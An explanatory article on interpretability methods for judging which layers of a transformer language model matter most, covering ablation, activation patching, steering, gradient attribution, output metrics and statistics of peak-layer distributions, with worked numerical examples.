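# Which layers of a large language model matter most, and why the peak is often reported in the upper-middle layers

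## What a layer does and what it means for a layer to matter

A large language model is a neural network that, given some text, computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. Nearly all current language models are decoder-only transformers, which are stacks of similar processing stages called layers. In each layer, a position in the text receives information only from itself and earlier positions. Small models have a dozen layers and the largest have more than a hundred. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how such networks work internally, have long tried to find out which layers matter most for a given output. A recurring answer is that the most influential layer usually lies somewhat above the middle of the stack. How well that answer holds depends on what "influential" means and how researchers measure it.

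### From text to next-token probabilities

A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model then turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers called its embedding. The largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, vectors of 1,600 numbers and 48 layers, according to nostalgebraist's *interpreting GPT* (2020). Each layer in turn changes the vector at each position but not how many numbers it contains. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a matrix, the unembedding, to get one score (a logit) for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their total. The probabilities at each position are the model's prediction of the next token.

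Each layer is one transformer block with two sublayers. The attention sublayer moves information between positions. It computes a query, a key and a value vector for each position. The dot product of one position's query with another's key, after scaling and a softmax, sets how much of the second position's value flows into the first. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) sublayer is a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. It expands the vector to a much greater width, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back to the original width. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), attention mainly routes and combines information across positions, while MLPs often transform features and retrieve facts.

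Neither sublayer replaces the vector that comes in. Each computes an update and adds it. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, give the equations for the usual design, in which a normalisation step (Norm) rescales the input of each sublayer. For layer l:

a(l) = Attention(Norm(h(l)))

m(l) = MLP(Norm(h(l) + a(l)))

h(l+1) = h(l) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l) is the residual stream, the running vector at each position, as it enters layer l. The layer adds a(l) + m(l) to the stream, and this sum is the layer's contribution.

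Now number the layers from 0 to L − 1 and let h(0) be the embedding. The first layer gives h(1) = h(0) + a(0) + m(0). Putting this into the equation for the second layer gives h(2) = h(0) + a(0) + m(0) + a(1) + m(1). Repeating the substitution up to the top of the stack gives

h(L) = h(0) + [a(0) + m(0)] + [a(1) + m(1)] + … + [a(L−1) + m(L−1)]

The final state is the embedding plus the sum of all layer contributions. The model applies a final normalisation to this state, then the unembedding.

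The terms in this sum depend on one another, so ranking the layers by the size of their terms can be misleading. If an experimenter removes layer 5 from a 32-layer model, the vector a(5) + m(5) disappears from the sum, and layers 6 to 31 also receive altered inputs and compute different terms. A layer whose term is small can therefore have a large effect through the layers above it.

The equations also describe only one design, though a very common one. In the Pythia models, attention and MLP run in parallel on the same input, which changes how m(l) is computed but not the form of the sum. Some newer architectures differ more. The hyper-connection models in *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) have several parallel residual streams. Models with attention residuals, the subject of *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (2026), feed each sublayer a weighted mixture of earlier outputs. Findings about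 a single residual stream need to be retested in such models.

### Depth as a fraction

GPT-2 has 12 layers in its smallest version and 48 in its largest, so "layer 11" means little without the total. Researchers therefore often use relative depth, a layer's number divided by the number of layers, which runs from 0 at the input to 1 at the output. Layer 11 of 16, layer 22 of 32 and layer 33 of 48 all have a relative depth of 0.69. Some researchers count layers from zero and others from one, which changes the relative depth by 0.03 in a 32-layer model and by 0.08 in a 12-layer one.

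There is some evidence that describing a layer's position as a fraction of total depth is more than a convenience. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps from every layer of a shallow Qwen model to every layer of a deeper, separately trained one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best.

"Upper-middle" has no standard boundaries, but a reasonable band is 0.5 to about 0.85 of a model's depth, or layers 16 to 27 of 32. Labels vary a good deal between papers, so it is safer to compare relative depths. *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (2022) studies encoder models, which, unlike decoders, process a text in both directions. It divides depth into thirds at 0.33 and 0.67, finds the largest causal effects at 0.5, 0.54 and 0.73, and describes all three as inside or near the middle. All three also fall in the upper-middle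 band used here, while layer 22 of 32, which is in that band too, would count as "final" under the paper's scheme.

### Information that is present and information that the model uses

A layer is causally important for an output to the extent that changing the layer or its activations (the vectors it computes on a particular input) changes the output. Researchers can make such a change by removing the layer's contribution (ablation), copying in activations from a run on another input (activation patching), or adding a chosen vector to the residual stream (steering).

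Researchers test for decodability, a different property, by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts some fact about the input, such as a word's part of speech, from the activations at one layer. High accuracy shows that the information is present, but not that later layers use it. Barez and colleagues point out that it may be left over from earlier processing. Elazar and colleagues tested this directly in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). They erased the directions in the activations from which a linear probe could recover a property, then checked whether the model got worse at predicting words. They found that high probe accuracy did not guarantee that the model relied on the property. The replication in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found somewhat different numbers but supported the same general conclusion.

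Layers where a concept is about equally readable can differ widely in how much they affect the output. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven open models from the Qwen and Gemma families on hospital discharge notes that medical coders had sorted into 17 disease categories. The category could be read from the activations almost equally well at every depth. The study then added the vector for the correct category to the residual stream, one layer at a time, and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. In the five Qwen models, the effect was largest at roughly 60–85% of depth. In Qwen3-8B-Base, the change was 0.283 inside that band and 0.022 at other depths where the category was about as readable. In all six Gemma models, the effect was largest in early layers, between layer 2 and layer 11. But the Gemma effects were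 tiny (at most about 0.02), and for two of the models the confidence interval included zero, so the evidence that early layers matter most in Gemma is weak.

Going by readability alone can also lead an experimenter to choose too late a layer. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) examines how Llama-3-8B-Instruct represents the boundary between numbers with different digit counts. The boundary is clearest in the geometry of the middle-to-late layers, but patching the relevant direction at layer 16 changed the model's confidence by only 0.018, compared with 0.621 at layer 5.

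The two measures sometimes agree. *It's How You Ask* (2026) compared prompts in wording associated with women and with men, using a 28-layer model. Probe accuracy for the wording style peaked at layer 5, and patching had its largest effects in layers 0 to 7. The patching curve was fairly flat, though. The average shift in the output distribution was about 6.6 at its highest and still 5.4 at layer 22, so the peak layer's effect was only slightly larger than the rest.

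The same caution applies to quantities taken directly from the architecture. In the attention-residual model of *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, each sublayer's mixing weights show how much it draws on each source. The MLP sublayers gave the original embedding less than half the weight they gave the current block's output, yet cutting off the embedding lowered the correct answer's log-probability about five times as much as cutting off the block's output.

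The logit lens, a decoding method very common in work on depth, needs no training. It applies the model's final unembedding to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, as though that layer were the last. This gives a provisional next-token distribution at each layer, which shows how early the eventual answer becomes visible.

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) found that probes for a word's meaning in context were most accurate around the middle of the network. At that depth the logit lens still gave a very spread-out distribution, which narrowed only in later layers. Information can therefore be present well before it is ready for output. This too is evidence about what can be decoded from a layer. Intermediate vectors may hold information in a form that the unembedding cannot extract, and a token that the lens does bring up may play no part in the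 later computation.

### The claim about upper-middle layers

An input's peak layer is the one where an intervention changes the output most, found by intervening on every layer in turn. The claim about the upper-middle peak is that, across a large set of inputs, the distribution of peak layers by relative depth has a single mode above the midpoint and is negatively skewed, with a longer tail towards the early layers than towards the output.

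This allows many inputs to peak early. It also differs from what most studies report, which is that the average importance curve peaks above the midpoint. Suppose one input gives importance scores of 10, 6 and 0 at layers 8, 15 and 22, and another gives 0, 6 and 10. The averages are 5, 6 and 5, so the average curve peaks at layer 15 even though neither input's curve does.

The choice of layer matters in practice to people who modify models. Methods for editing a stored fact, such as ROME, rewrite MLP weights at a layer chosen using causal experiments. Steering also requires choosing a layer, and the same layer may not suit every input. *Where to Steer* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) compares the best fixed layer with the best layer for each input. It measures steerability, the rate at which a model's preference for the target answer rises with the strength of the added vector. Choosing the layer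 separately for each input improved steerability by an average of 55% in Llama-2-7B-Chat and 86% in Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. These gains are an upper limit for practical methods, because they assume that each input's best layer is already known from a full sweep.

A probe that monitors a model for signs of hidden behaviour only has to detect them, so a layer with little causal importance may work well. When engineers prune layers to make a model cheaper to run, misjudging a layer's importance directly reduces performance, and how important a layer appears depends as much on the test as on the layer. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) found that most layers after the first few looked dispensable when models were scored on the likelihood of given answers, but that middle and deeper layers were necessary for reasoning when the models had to generate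 text.

Causal measurements also differ on which layers matter most. Lad and colleagues found that deleting layers did the most harm at the two ends of the network, and that removing the first layer was catastrophic in every model they tried. *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (2026) found a late peak by replacing a whole layer's activations on a harmful prompt with those from a harmless counterpart. The swap moved the output towards the harmless one mainly in the late layers, but it had the opposite effect in the final layer. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that changing only the kind of intervention can move the peak. On the same models and the same calendar and clock arithmetic tasks, interventions centred on the input had larger effects in earlier layers, and those centred on the output had larger effects in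 later ones.

Which layer is "responsible" for a failure depends on what "responsible" means. Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, studied errors that language models make when a prompt contains typos or similar noise. They mapped where the noise changes the activations most, where restoring clean activations (patching) corrects the answer, and where a small trained add-on (an adapter) can compensate. The three maps peaked at different layers. In the two models with the most reliable patching, the first two maps were strongly negatively correlated (−0.72 to −0.88), although neighbouring layers behave so similarly that each correlation rests on only three to five effectively independent points. On grade-school mathematics problems, adapters did the most damage at the layers that the diagnostics had identified.

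## Choosing how to measure a layer's importance

To measure a layer's importance, an experimenter has to decide what to change in the layer, at which token positions to change it, and how to score the effect on the output. Each of these decisions can move the peak. Most procedures follow one outline. The experimenter runs the model normally and records a score M for its output, then runs it again with something changed at layer l, lets all later layers recompute, and records the new score. The effect of the change is

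E(l) = M(normal run) − M(changed run)

and a sweep repeats the second run for every layer.

### Removing or replacing a layer's contribution

The simplest way to test a layer's importance is to skip it. The model usually still works because each layer only adds to the residual stream. When layer l is skipped, the next layer receives layer l's input unchanged, so h(l+1) = h(l). *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi, 2024) skips one sublayer at a time, so a sublayer that returned f(x) + x now returns x.

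Write c(l) for the layer's contribution, a(l) + m(l). Skipping the layer sets c(l) to zero, so skipping is the same thing as zero ablation of the contribution. (Zeroing the residual stream itself would be far more destructive, since it would also erase everything the earlier layers wrote.) There are two common alternatives to zero:

- mean ablation replaces c(l) with its average over a set of inputs
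- resample ablation replaces c(l) with the value that the same layer computed on one other input

Mean and resample ablation are preferable to zero ablation because zero isn't a neutral value for a layer's output. Suppose a layer adds nearly the same vector on every input, and later layers have come to depend on it during training. Zero ablation removes that vector and may wreck the output, even though the layer carries almost no information about the particular input. Mean ablation keeps the constant part and removes only what varies between inputs. Resample ablation inserts a value that the layer can actually produce, which an average may not be.

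Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, removed sets of attention heads and MLP sublayers from five models of up to 4 billion parameters and compared the accuracy lost under zero and mean ablation. Across pairs of tasks, the two losses had a correlation of 0.97. This suggests that the replacement value matters little in experiments that remove many components together. It is weaker evidence about single layers, where a small change in the scores can swap the first and second places.

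### Direct and total effects

A layer's total effect includes how later layers respond when its contribution c(l) changes. To measure the direct effect, which excludes those responses, the experimenter changes c(l) but holds all later contributions at their values from the normal run. When the score is a difference between two logits, the experimenter can use a shortcut called direct logit attribution, which takes the dot product of c(l), scaled as the final normalisation would scale it, with the difference between the two tokens' unembedding vectors.

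A network of four layers, in which every contribution is a single number, shows how far apart the two effects can be. Layer 1 writes c1 = 1. Layer 2 copies it (c2 = c1), layer 3 doubles what layer 2 wrote (c3 = 2·c2), and layer 4 cancels half of what layer 3 wrote (c4 = −0.5·c3). The output is the sum of the four contributions, 1 + 1 + 2 − 1 = 3.

Skipping layer 1 leaves the later layers nothing to work on, so the output falls from 3 to 0. Skipping layer 2 leaves only c1, and the output falls to 1. Skipping layer 3 removes its contribution of 2, but layer 4 then has nothing to cancel, so the output falls only to 2. Skipping layer 4 raises the output to 4.

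| Layer | Direct contribution | Fall in output when skipped | Shapley value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.92 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.42 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | −0.25 |

The direct contributions peak at layer 3, and the effects of skipping a layer peak at layer 1. Both columns correctly describe the same network on the same input, so a researcher who didn't name the measure could defend calling either layer the most important.

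Some layers in real models respond as layer 4 does. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes late MLP sublayers that lower the score of the most likely token, and self-repair, in which ablating one attention sublayer causes another to make up part of the loss. Self-repair makes a layer's total effect smaller than its direct effect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, put the compensation found in *The Hydra Effect* at about 70% of the lost contribution, so the ablated component's effect is still visible but much smaller.

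The skipping effects in the table add up to 5, although the output is only 3. Layers 1, 2 and 3 each receive credit for the 2 that layer 3 writes, because removing any one of them removes it. Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, divide the credit instead. Let N be the set of all n layers, and let v(S) be the model's score when only the layers in a subset S are active. The Shapley value of layer i is

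φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all subsets S of N that do not contain i. This equals the average gain from switching layer i on, taken over every order in which one could switch the layers on. In the example, layer 2 adds nothing in orders where it comes before layer 1, so its value is lower than its skipping effect. The four values sum to 3, and the peak stays at layer 1.

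The exact calculation needs a run for every subset, or 2^n runs. Zhang and colleagues, who count each attention and MLP sublayer as a separate player, take two shortcuts. They remove at most four sublayers at once, because a model missing many sublayers does no better than guessing, and they remove sublayers together only if they are adjacent. For a 32-layer model with 64 sublayers, this cuts the number of runs to 248. The second shortcut assumes that distant layers interact weakly. This could understate the importance of a layer whose output is used mainly by much later layers, so their finding that the earliest layers matter most depends partly on that assumption.

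### Copying activations from another run

Ablation disturbs everything that a layer does. Activation patching isolates the layer's role in one difference between two inputs. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the usual version with the clean prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the corrupted prompt "The Colosseum is in":

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
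2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, overwriting one activation with the saved clean one, and see how far the answer moves from "Rome" back towards "Paris".

The restoring direction, also called denoising, copies one clean activation into the corrupted run to test whether it is sufficient to bring the behaviour back. In the corrupting direction, or noising, one corrupted activation is copied into the clean run. If the behaviour is lost, the activation it replaced was necessary.

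Heimersheim and Nanda stress that corrupting and restoring activations are not symmetric, and one of their examples shows how the choice can change which layers a sweep finds. In the example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. An attention head in layer 0 copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in layer 1 responds to the combination. The corrupted prompt is two random words. Corrupting either the head or the neuron breaks the answer, so a corrupting sweep finds both layers. A restoring sweep finds only layer 1. Restoring the head alone does nothing because the word "Peace" is still missing, while restoring the neuron alone recovers the answer because its clean value already reflects the clean output of layer 0.

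The later component has the advantage here because the computation is serial and needs two ingredients. When components are redundant, corrupting is the weaker test. If either of two heads can supply the answer, corrupting one changes nothing, whereas restoring either one recovers the answer. No sweep that patches one place at a time can detect every such interaction. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) quantifies this limit for an idealised class of interactions, those up to third order between sites joined by affine connections (linear maps plus a constant). Single-site patching misses 30.0% of the dimensions of that class with two sites and 71.4% with five.

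The corrupted prompt also determines what a sweep can find. Swapping the Colosseum for the Louvre traces the landmark, and asking for the country instead of the city traces the requested attribute. Translating the sentence into Italian traces the language and may leave the mechanism for recalling the fact unaffected. All three sweeps involve the same fact, but they need not peak at the same layer.

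A layer's measured importance also depends on the kind of corruption used. Zhang and Nanda compared two kinds on 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. One replaced the subject with a similar one, and the other added large random noise to the subject's embedding. They then restored MLP outputs at the subject's last token, five adjacent layers at a time. With noise, recovery peaked clearly around layer 16. With replacement, the peak was hardly noticeable, and across window sizes it was two to five times lower. They suspect that noise pushes the model into states that never occur in training. In a separate task in GPT-2 small, attention heads that normally put 0.58 of their attention on the correct name put only 0.26 on it after noise was added, and 0.21 on the wrong name. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, however, replacement gave the sharper peak.

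Restoring several layers at once also sharpens peaks. In the same GPT-2 XL experiments, restoring one MLP at a time gave only a weak peak at layer 15. Windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum of the single-layer effects inside them. A window's peak is a joint effect of its layers, so assigning it to the centre layer overstates how precisely the experiment located the effect.

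### Steering and gradient estimates

Steering starts from a direction instead of a second run. The experimenter collects activations at layer l for two groups of inputs, such as positive and negative reviews, and takes the difference between the group means as the vector v. On a new input, the stream then becomes

h(l) → h(l) + αv

at some or all positions, where α sets the strength. The layer's score is the resulting change in behaviour, or the slope of that change as α grows. A steering sweep shows where a push of this kind is effective. The model need not use the layer for the behaviour in its ordinary runs. The comparison between layers also depends on whether v has a fixed length or a length proportional to that of the stream at each layer.

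All of these methods need at least one run per layer, and many more if the experimenter wants to test individual heads or neurons. Gradient attribution estimates all the effects together. For a clean contribution c(l) and a corrupted one c′(l), attribution patching computes

score(l) = [c′(l) − c(l)] · ∂M/∂c(l)

This is the change in M that the corrupted contribution would cause if M were a straight-line function of it. The gradient includes every path from the layer to the output, so the score estimates a total effect. In the four-layer example, the gradient at layer 1 is 1 + 1 + 2 − 1 = 3. Because that example is linear, replacing each contribution with zero gives the exact effect of skipping each layer.

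Real networks are nonlinear, so the error in a gradient-based estimate depends on where one takes the gradient. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, measured this error at the last state before the output, where they knew the true effect. With the gradient taken halfway between the two runs' states, the median error was between 0.05% and 3.8%, depending on the model. Taking it at the state of one run, as attribution patching does, roughly doubled the error and reversed its sign. The error could be larger lower in the network, where many nonlinear layers still follow.

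A worse failure occurs when the gradient is near zero even though the activation matters, for instance because the model already gives its answer a probability close to 1. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) addresses this by averaging the gradient over several points, usually five, on the straight line between the corrupted and clean input embeddings. Relevance patching (RelP) uses a single gradient but treats attention patterns and normalisation scales as constants when computing it.

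### Scoring the change in the output

For a prompt with a correct answer r and a competing answer r′, the usual score is the logit difference,

LD = logit(r) − logit(r′)

In patching experiments, researchers often rescale it to a recovery:

R = [LD(patched) − LD(corrupted)] / [LD(clean) − LD(corrupted)]

A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it restored the clean result. Apart from the final normalisation, logits are linear in the residual stream, so a component that adds a fixed vector to the stream changes the logit difference (LD) by about the same amount regardless of what other components add. A component that raises both answers' logits equally doesn't change LD.

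Probability does not rise in proportion to the logit. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. This affects which layers stand out in their sweep over GPT-2 medium with the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". Around layer 17, a modest rise in the logit difference became a jump in probability. The rank of the correct answer jumped around layer 15 and was flat elsewhere. The log probability stopped rising after layer 17, although the logit difference kept rising. Some of these apparent turning points therefore come from the choice of score.

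Probability also can't fall below zero, so measuring it can miss heads that work against the correct answer. Zhang and Nanda studied one such head in GPT-2 small. In the corrupted runs, the correct answer's probability was already only 0.03 on average, so no patch could lower it by more than that. This effect was too small for them to detect the head using probability, but they could detect it using the logit difference.

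The logit difference can also make damage to the model look like a partial recovery. A corrupted run usually gives the wrong answer a high probability, so a patch that only flattens the model's predictions will lower the wrong answer's logit. Checking the two logits separately guards against this.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distribution over next tokens t:

KL = Σ P_clean(t) · log[ P_clean(t) / P(t) ]

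It suits experiments with no single correct answer because it responds to any change from the clean output, but this also means it cannot distinguish help from harm. In the four-layer example, a score that ignored the sign would rank layers 3 and 4 equally, even though skipping them moves the output in opposite directions.

Accuracy is too coarse for a sweep across layers, even though it is what most users of a model care about. It registers only changes that move an answer across a threshold. If five layers each contribute a fifth of the change needed to cross it, a sweep may show the whole effect at whichever layer completes the change, or no effect at any of them. Accuracy works better for confirming that a whole set of components matters.

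Scoring generated text is the most demanding option. The intervention stays in place while the model writes many tokens, and each token becomes input for the next, so small errors can add up to a wrong final answer. This may help explain why *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers* found more layers necessary under this kind of scoring. Long answers also need a rule or a grader to judge whether they are correct, which adds another source of variation.

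### Token position and whole-state patching

An intervention can cover all token positions or only one. Ablation studies usually remove a layer at every position, so the result combines the layer's effects at different tokens. Patching studies often pick a single position, such as the last token of the subject or of the prompt. The measured difference between positions also depends on the metric. In Zhang and Nanda's experiments with replaced subjects, the summed effect at the subject's last token was 4.33 times that at its middle tokens when they measured probability, but 1.22 times when they measured the logit difference.

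The choice of token position matters most in whole-state patching, which copies the entire residual stream at one layer and position. Part of the result follows from the architecture alone. Suppose the clean and corrupted prompts have the same length and differ only in the subject, a single token that comes before the last position. Let R(k) be the recovery from copying the clean state after k of the L layers.

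At the last position, the state before any layer has run is the embedding of the last token, which is the same in both prompts, so R(0) = 0. After all L layers, the model computes the next token only from the state at this position, so copying it reproduces the clean output exactly and R(L) = 1.

The order is reversed at the subject position. Copying the subject's embedding before the first layer removes the only difference between the prompts, so R(0) = 1. After the last layer, no attention sublayer remains to carry information from the subject to the last position, so R(L) = 0.

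If the experimenter copies the states at all positions, every layer above k runs on clean values, so R(k) = 1 at every depth. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove this identity, and the one for the final state at the last position, for any model in which each layer reads only the previous layer's output. The proof does not cover models with attention residuals, because their later sublayers also read earlier outputs that the patch has not restored.

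Whatever the model has learned, a patching sweep at the last position must end at full recovery (1), and one at the subject must start there, so the layer with the highest recovery can be an artefact of the procedure. The curve need not rise steadily in between, and it can exceed 1. In Pythia-410m, on a sentiment task, Tanyel and Ayvaz recovered 120.3% and 121.7% of the full effect at layers 14 and 15 by patching only the two words that differed. Where a curve reaches about 1 in the upper-middle layers and stays there, small fluctuations determine which layer scores highest on each input. Over many inputs, the highest-scoring layers would scatter across the upper part of the stack and could be mistaken for a genuine upper-middle peak.

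The place where the recovery curve rises is more informative than its peak. Suppose an eight-layer model gives recoveries at the last position of 0, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.7, 0.95, 1.02 and 1 after layers 1 to 8. The highest value comes after layer 7, but the largest step, 0.5, happens in layer 5, so that is where most of the information that settles the answer reaches the last position. At the subject position, the informative place is where the curve falls.

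Patching one layer's contribution, rather than the whole stream, avoids the forced endpoints. Restoring c(L−1) at the last position brings back one term of the final sum and leaves the rest corrupted. Restoring still favors later components, however, because each clean contribution already reflects the clean layers below it.

### Two studies of how much the method matters

Li and Subramani ran EAP-IG and RelP on the same five models and six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they kept the 10% of attention heads and MLP sublayers with the highest scores. They defined a task's circuit as the components kept in at least half of the examples. Most circuit components were in later layers under both methods, but the EAP-IG circuits drew more on early layers than the RelP circuits did for nearly every combination of model and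 task.

The two methods disagreed by much more than a slight shift in depth. Their scores on the same example had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. The choice of method also changed the circuit more than the choice of task did. The two methods' circuits for the same task shared 23% of the components that appeared in either, while two EAP-IG circuits for different tasks shared 56%.

Part of the difference in depth probably comes from the kinds of components that score well. In the two Gemma models, MLP sublayers made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the EAP-IG circuits. Gemma 2 2B has only 26 MLP sublayers, so a circuit of about 24 components includes nearly all of them and spreads almost evenly over depth whatever the task. RelP may also contribute to the difference because it treats attention patterns as constant, so an early layer gets no credit for changing where later heads attend. Depth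 also depends on the cut-off. Keeping only the top 1% of components shifted the EAP-IG circuits towards earlier layers in every model, except on addition in the Gemma models.

Ablation gives some reason to trust the EAP-IG selections more than RelP's. Removing the EAP-IG circuits reduced accuracy by an average of 56% of its original value beyond the loss from removing a random set of the same size and composition, compared with 11% for RelP. However, the EAP-IG circuits were usually larger, and the study did not check either method's individual scores against exact patching.

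The second study concerns methods that learn what to patch. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a vector d of length 1 and copies only the part of the state along d. If h is the state on the base input and Δ is the difference between the source and base states, the patched state is h + d(d·Δ). This patch often changes the output more than copying the entire state does, and researchers have taken this as a sign that DAS has isolated the concept well. Tanyel and Ayvaz asked whether the extra effect comes from the network or from training d.

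A two-dimensional example from their analysis shows how patching part of a state can have a larger effect than patching all of it. The two inputs' states differ by Δ = (1, 0), and the output increases by 1 for each unit along either axis, so it rises fastest along the diagonal (1, 1). Copying the whole state raises the output by 1. Patching only along the direction halfway between Δ and the diagonal raises it by 1.207, because this patch also shifts the state along the second axis, where the two inputs do not differ. Patching the rest of Δ as well would lower the output by 0.207. Training that rewards a larger effect favors such directions.

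They tested this on 90 tasks and fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. Just before the output, copying the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the input. DAS with the usual cross-entropy loss exceeded that effect in 1,096 of the 1,124 cases where their search had found a direction capable of exceeding it, typically by a factor of 1.6 to 3. Inside the six smallest models, they compared DAS with copying the whole state at 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region. DAS had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 (90%). At 4,300 combinations, DAS changed the output even though copying the whole state had no significant positive effect, alone or together with a second region. Most of these DAS effects were small.

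Training DAS instead to match the effect of whole-state patching at the same place removed most of the excess, and the match was close. An untrained difference of means also came close. This is mildly encouraging for steering, although the experiments tested only copying between runs, not adding a vector.

A depth profile built from learned directions can peak at the layer where training could most increase a direction's effect on the output. In one example, the 24-layer model Qwen2.5-0.5B judged a movie review. Copying the whole state at the word "cherished" in layer 10 had 9% of the effect on the verdict that switching the entire review had. The learned direction had 86%. With all later attention patterns held at their original values, the learned direction's effect also fell to 9%, so nearly all of its extra effect came from changing how later layers attend.

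## Counting peak layers across many inputs

A layer sweep on one input gives one importance score per layer, so a sweep on a thousand inputs gives a thousand curves. Researchers summarize these curves in two ways, and people call both summaries the distribution of important layers. A peak-layer histogram shows how many inputs have their highest score at each layer. An average importance curve shows each layer's mean score over all inputs. The claim that the peak is in the upper-middle layers is about the histogram.

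### How the histogram and the average curve can disagree

A histogram counts each input once, however strong its effects are, while an average gives more weight to inputs with strong effects. Suppose an experimenter tests five inputs at four layers of a 32-layer model and gets these scores:

| | Layer 6 | Layer 14 | Layer 22 | Layer 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input A | 2 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
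| Input B | 1 | 9 | 10 | 2 |
| Input C | 2 | 8 | 10 | 3 |
| Input D | 3 | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Input E | 80 | 40 | 16 | 8 |
| Average | 17.6 | 15.2 | 10.4 | 3.0 |
| Average after dividing each input's scores by its highest | 0.36 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.16 |
| Number of inputs that peak here | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Three of the five inputs peak at layer 22, so layer 22 is the histogram's mode. The average curve peaks at layer 6 because input E has much larger effects than the others. Dividing each input's scores by its own maximum gives every input the same maximum, and the average then peaks at layer 14. That layer is the best for only one input but a close second for three others.

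*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a correction of this kind. It compares a model's output when the prompt contains cues to the user's identity with its output on a neutral prompt, then measures how much of the difference each layer accounts for. Some prompts shifted the output strongly and others hardly at all, so the study divides each layer's effect by the total shift for that prompt. This keeps a few strongly affected prompts from dominating the ranking of layers. But even a normalised average can peak at a different layer from most inputs, as layer 14 in the table illustrates.

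Some average curves closely resemble the claimed peak in the upper-middle layers. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports one for a task in which a 12-layer model must complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Patching all the attention heads in a layer together accounted for 16.9% of the effect at layer 7, 22.3% at layer 8 and 29.4% at layer 9. At layers 10 and 11 the effect was small or slightly negative. The average peaks at a relative depth of 0.75, but it doesn't show how many individual prompts peak at layer 9.

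One can compute a skewness from an average curve by treating the scores as counts. The result describes how importance is spread across the layers, not how inputs differ, and the method fails when some scores are negative.

### Summary statistics for a sample of peak layers

Take ten inputs to a 32-layer model, with peak layers

8, 14, 18, 20, 21, 22, 22, 23, 24, 25

The ten peak layers sum to 197, so their mean is 19.7. The median is 21.5, halfway between the fifth and sixth values, and the mode is 22, the only layer that occurs twice. In relative depth, the mean, median and mode are 0.62, 0.67 and 0.69, all in the upper-middle band.

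The standard deviation s measures the spread. The squared distances from the mean add up to 242.1. Dividing by 10 gives a variance of 24.21, and its square root is 4.92 layers. (This is the population version. Dividing by 9 instead would give 5.19.)

Skewness measures asymmetry. *Moments of Causal Effects* (2025) gives the standard definition, the third central moment divided by the variance to the power 3/2. For peak layers x₁ to xₙ with mean x̄, this is

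skewness = [ (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̄)³ ] / s³

Cubing keeps the sign of each distance, so values far below the mean pull the result down and values far above it push it up. In the sample, the cubed distances add up to −1,500.8 and average −150.1. Dividing this average by 4.92³, or about 119.1, gives a skewness of −1.26. The negative sign means the longer tail is on the left, towards the early layers. Skewness has no units, so it is the same for layer numbers and relative depths.

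Cubing also gives distant values a lot of influence. The input that peaks at layer 8 contributes −1,602 to the sum, which is larger in magnitude than the total. Without that input, the skewness is −0.95, and without the input at layer 14 as well, it is only −0.33. The median rises only from 21.5 to 22 in both cases. Skewness from ten inputs therefore provides almost no evidence about a model. With 1,000 independent inputs from a normal distribution, the standard error would be about √(6/1000), or 0.08, and a value of −1.26 would be hard to attribute to chance.

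None of these statistics shows whether the histogram has one peak or two. If half of the inputs peaked at layer 2 and half at layer 30, the mean would be 16, the skewness would be zero, and no input would peak near the mean. Hartigan's dip test checks for more than one peak by comparing the sample's cumulative distribution with the closest one that has a single mode. The dip is the largest vertical gap between the two. For n inputs, it can be as low as 1/(2n), and it approaches its upper limit of 0.25 when the inputs divide evenly between two separate points.

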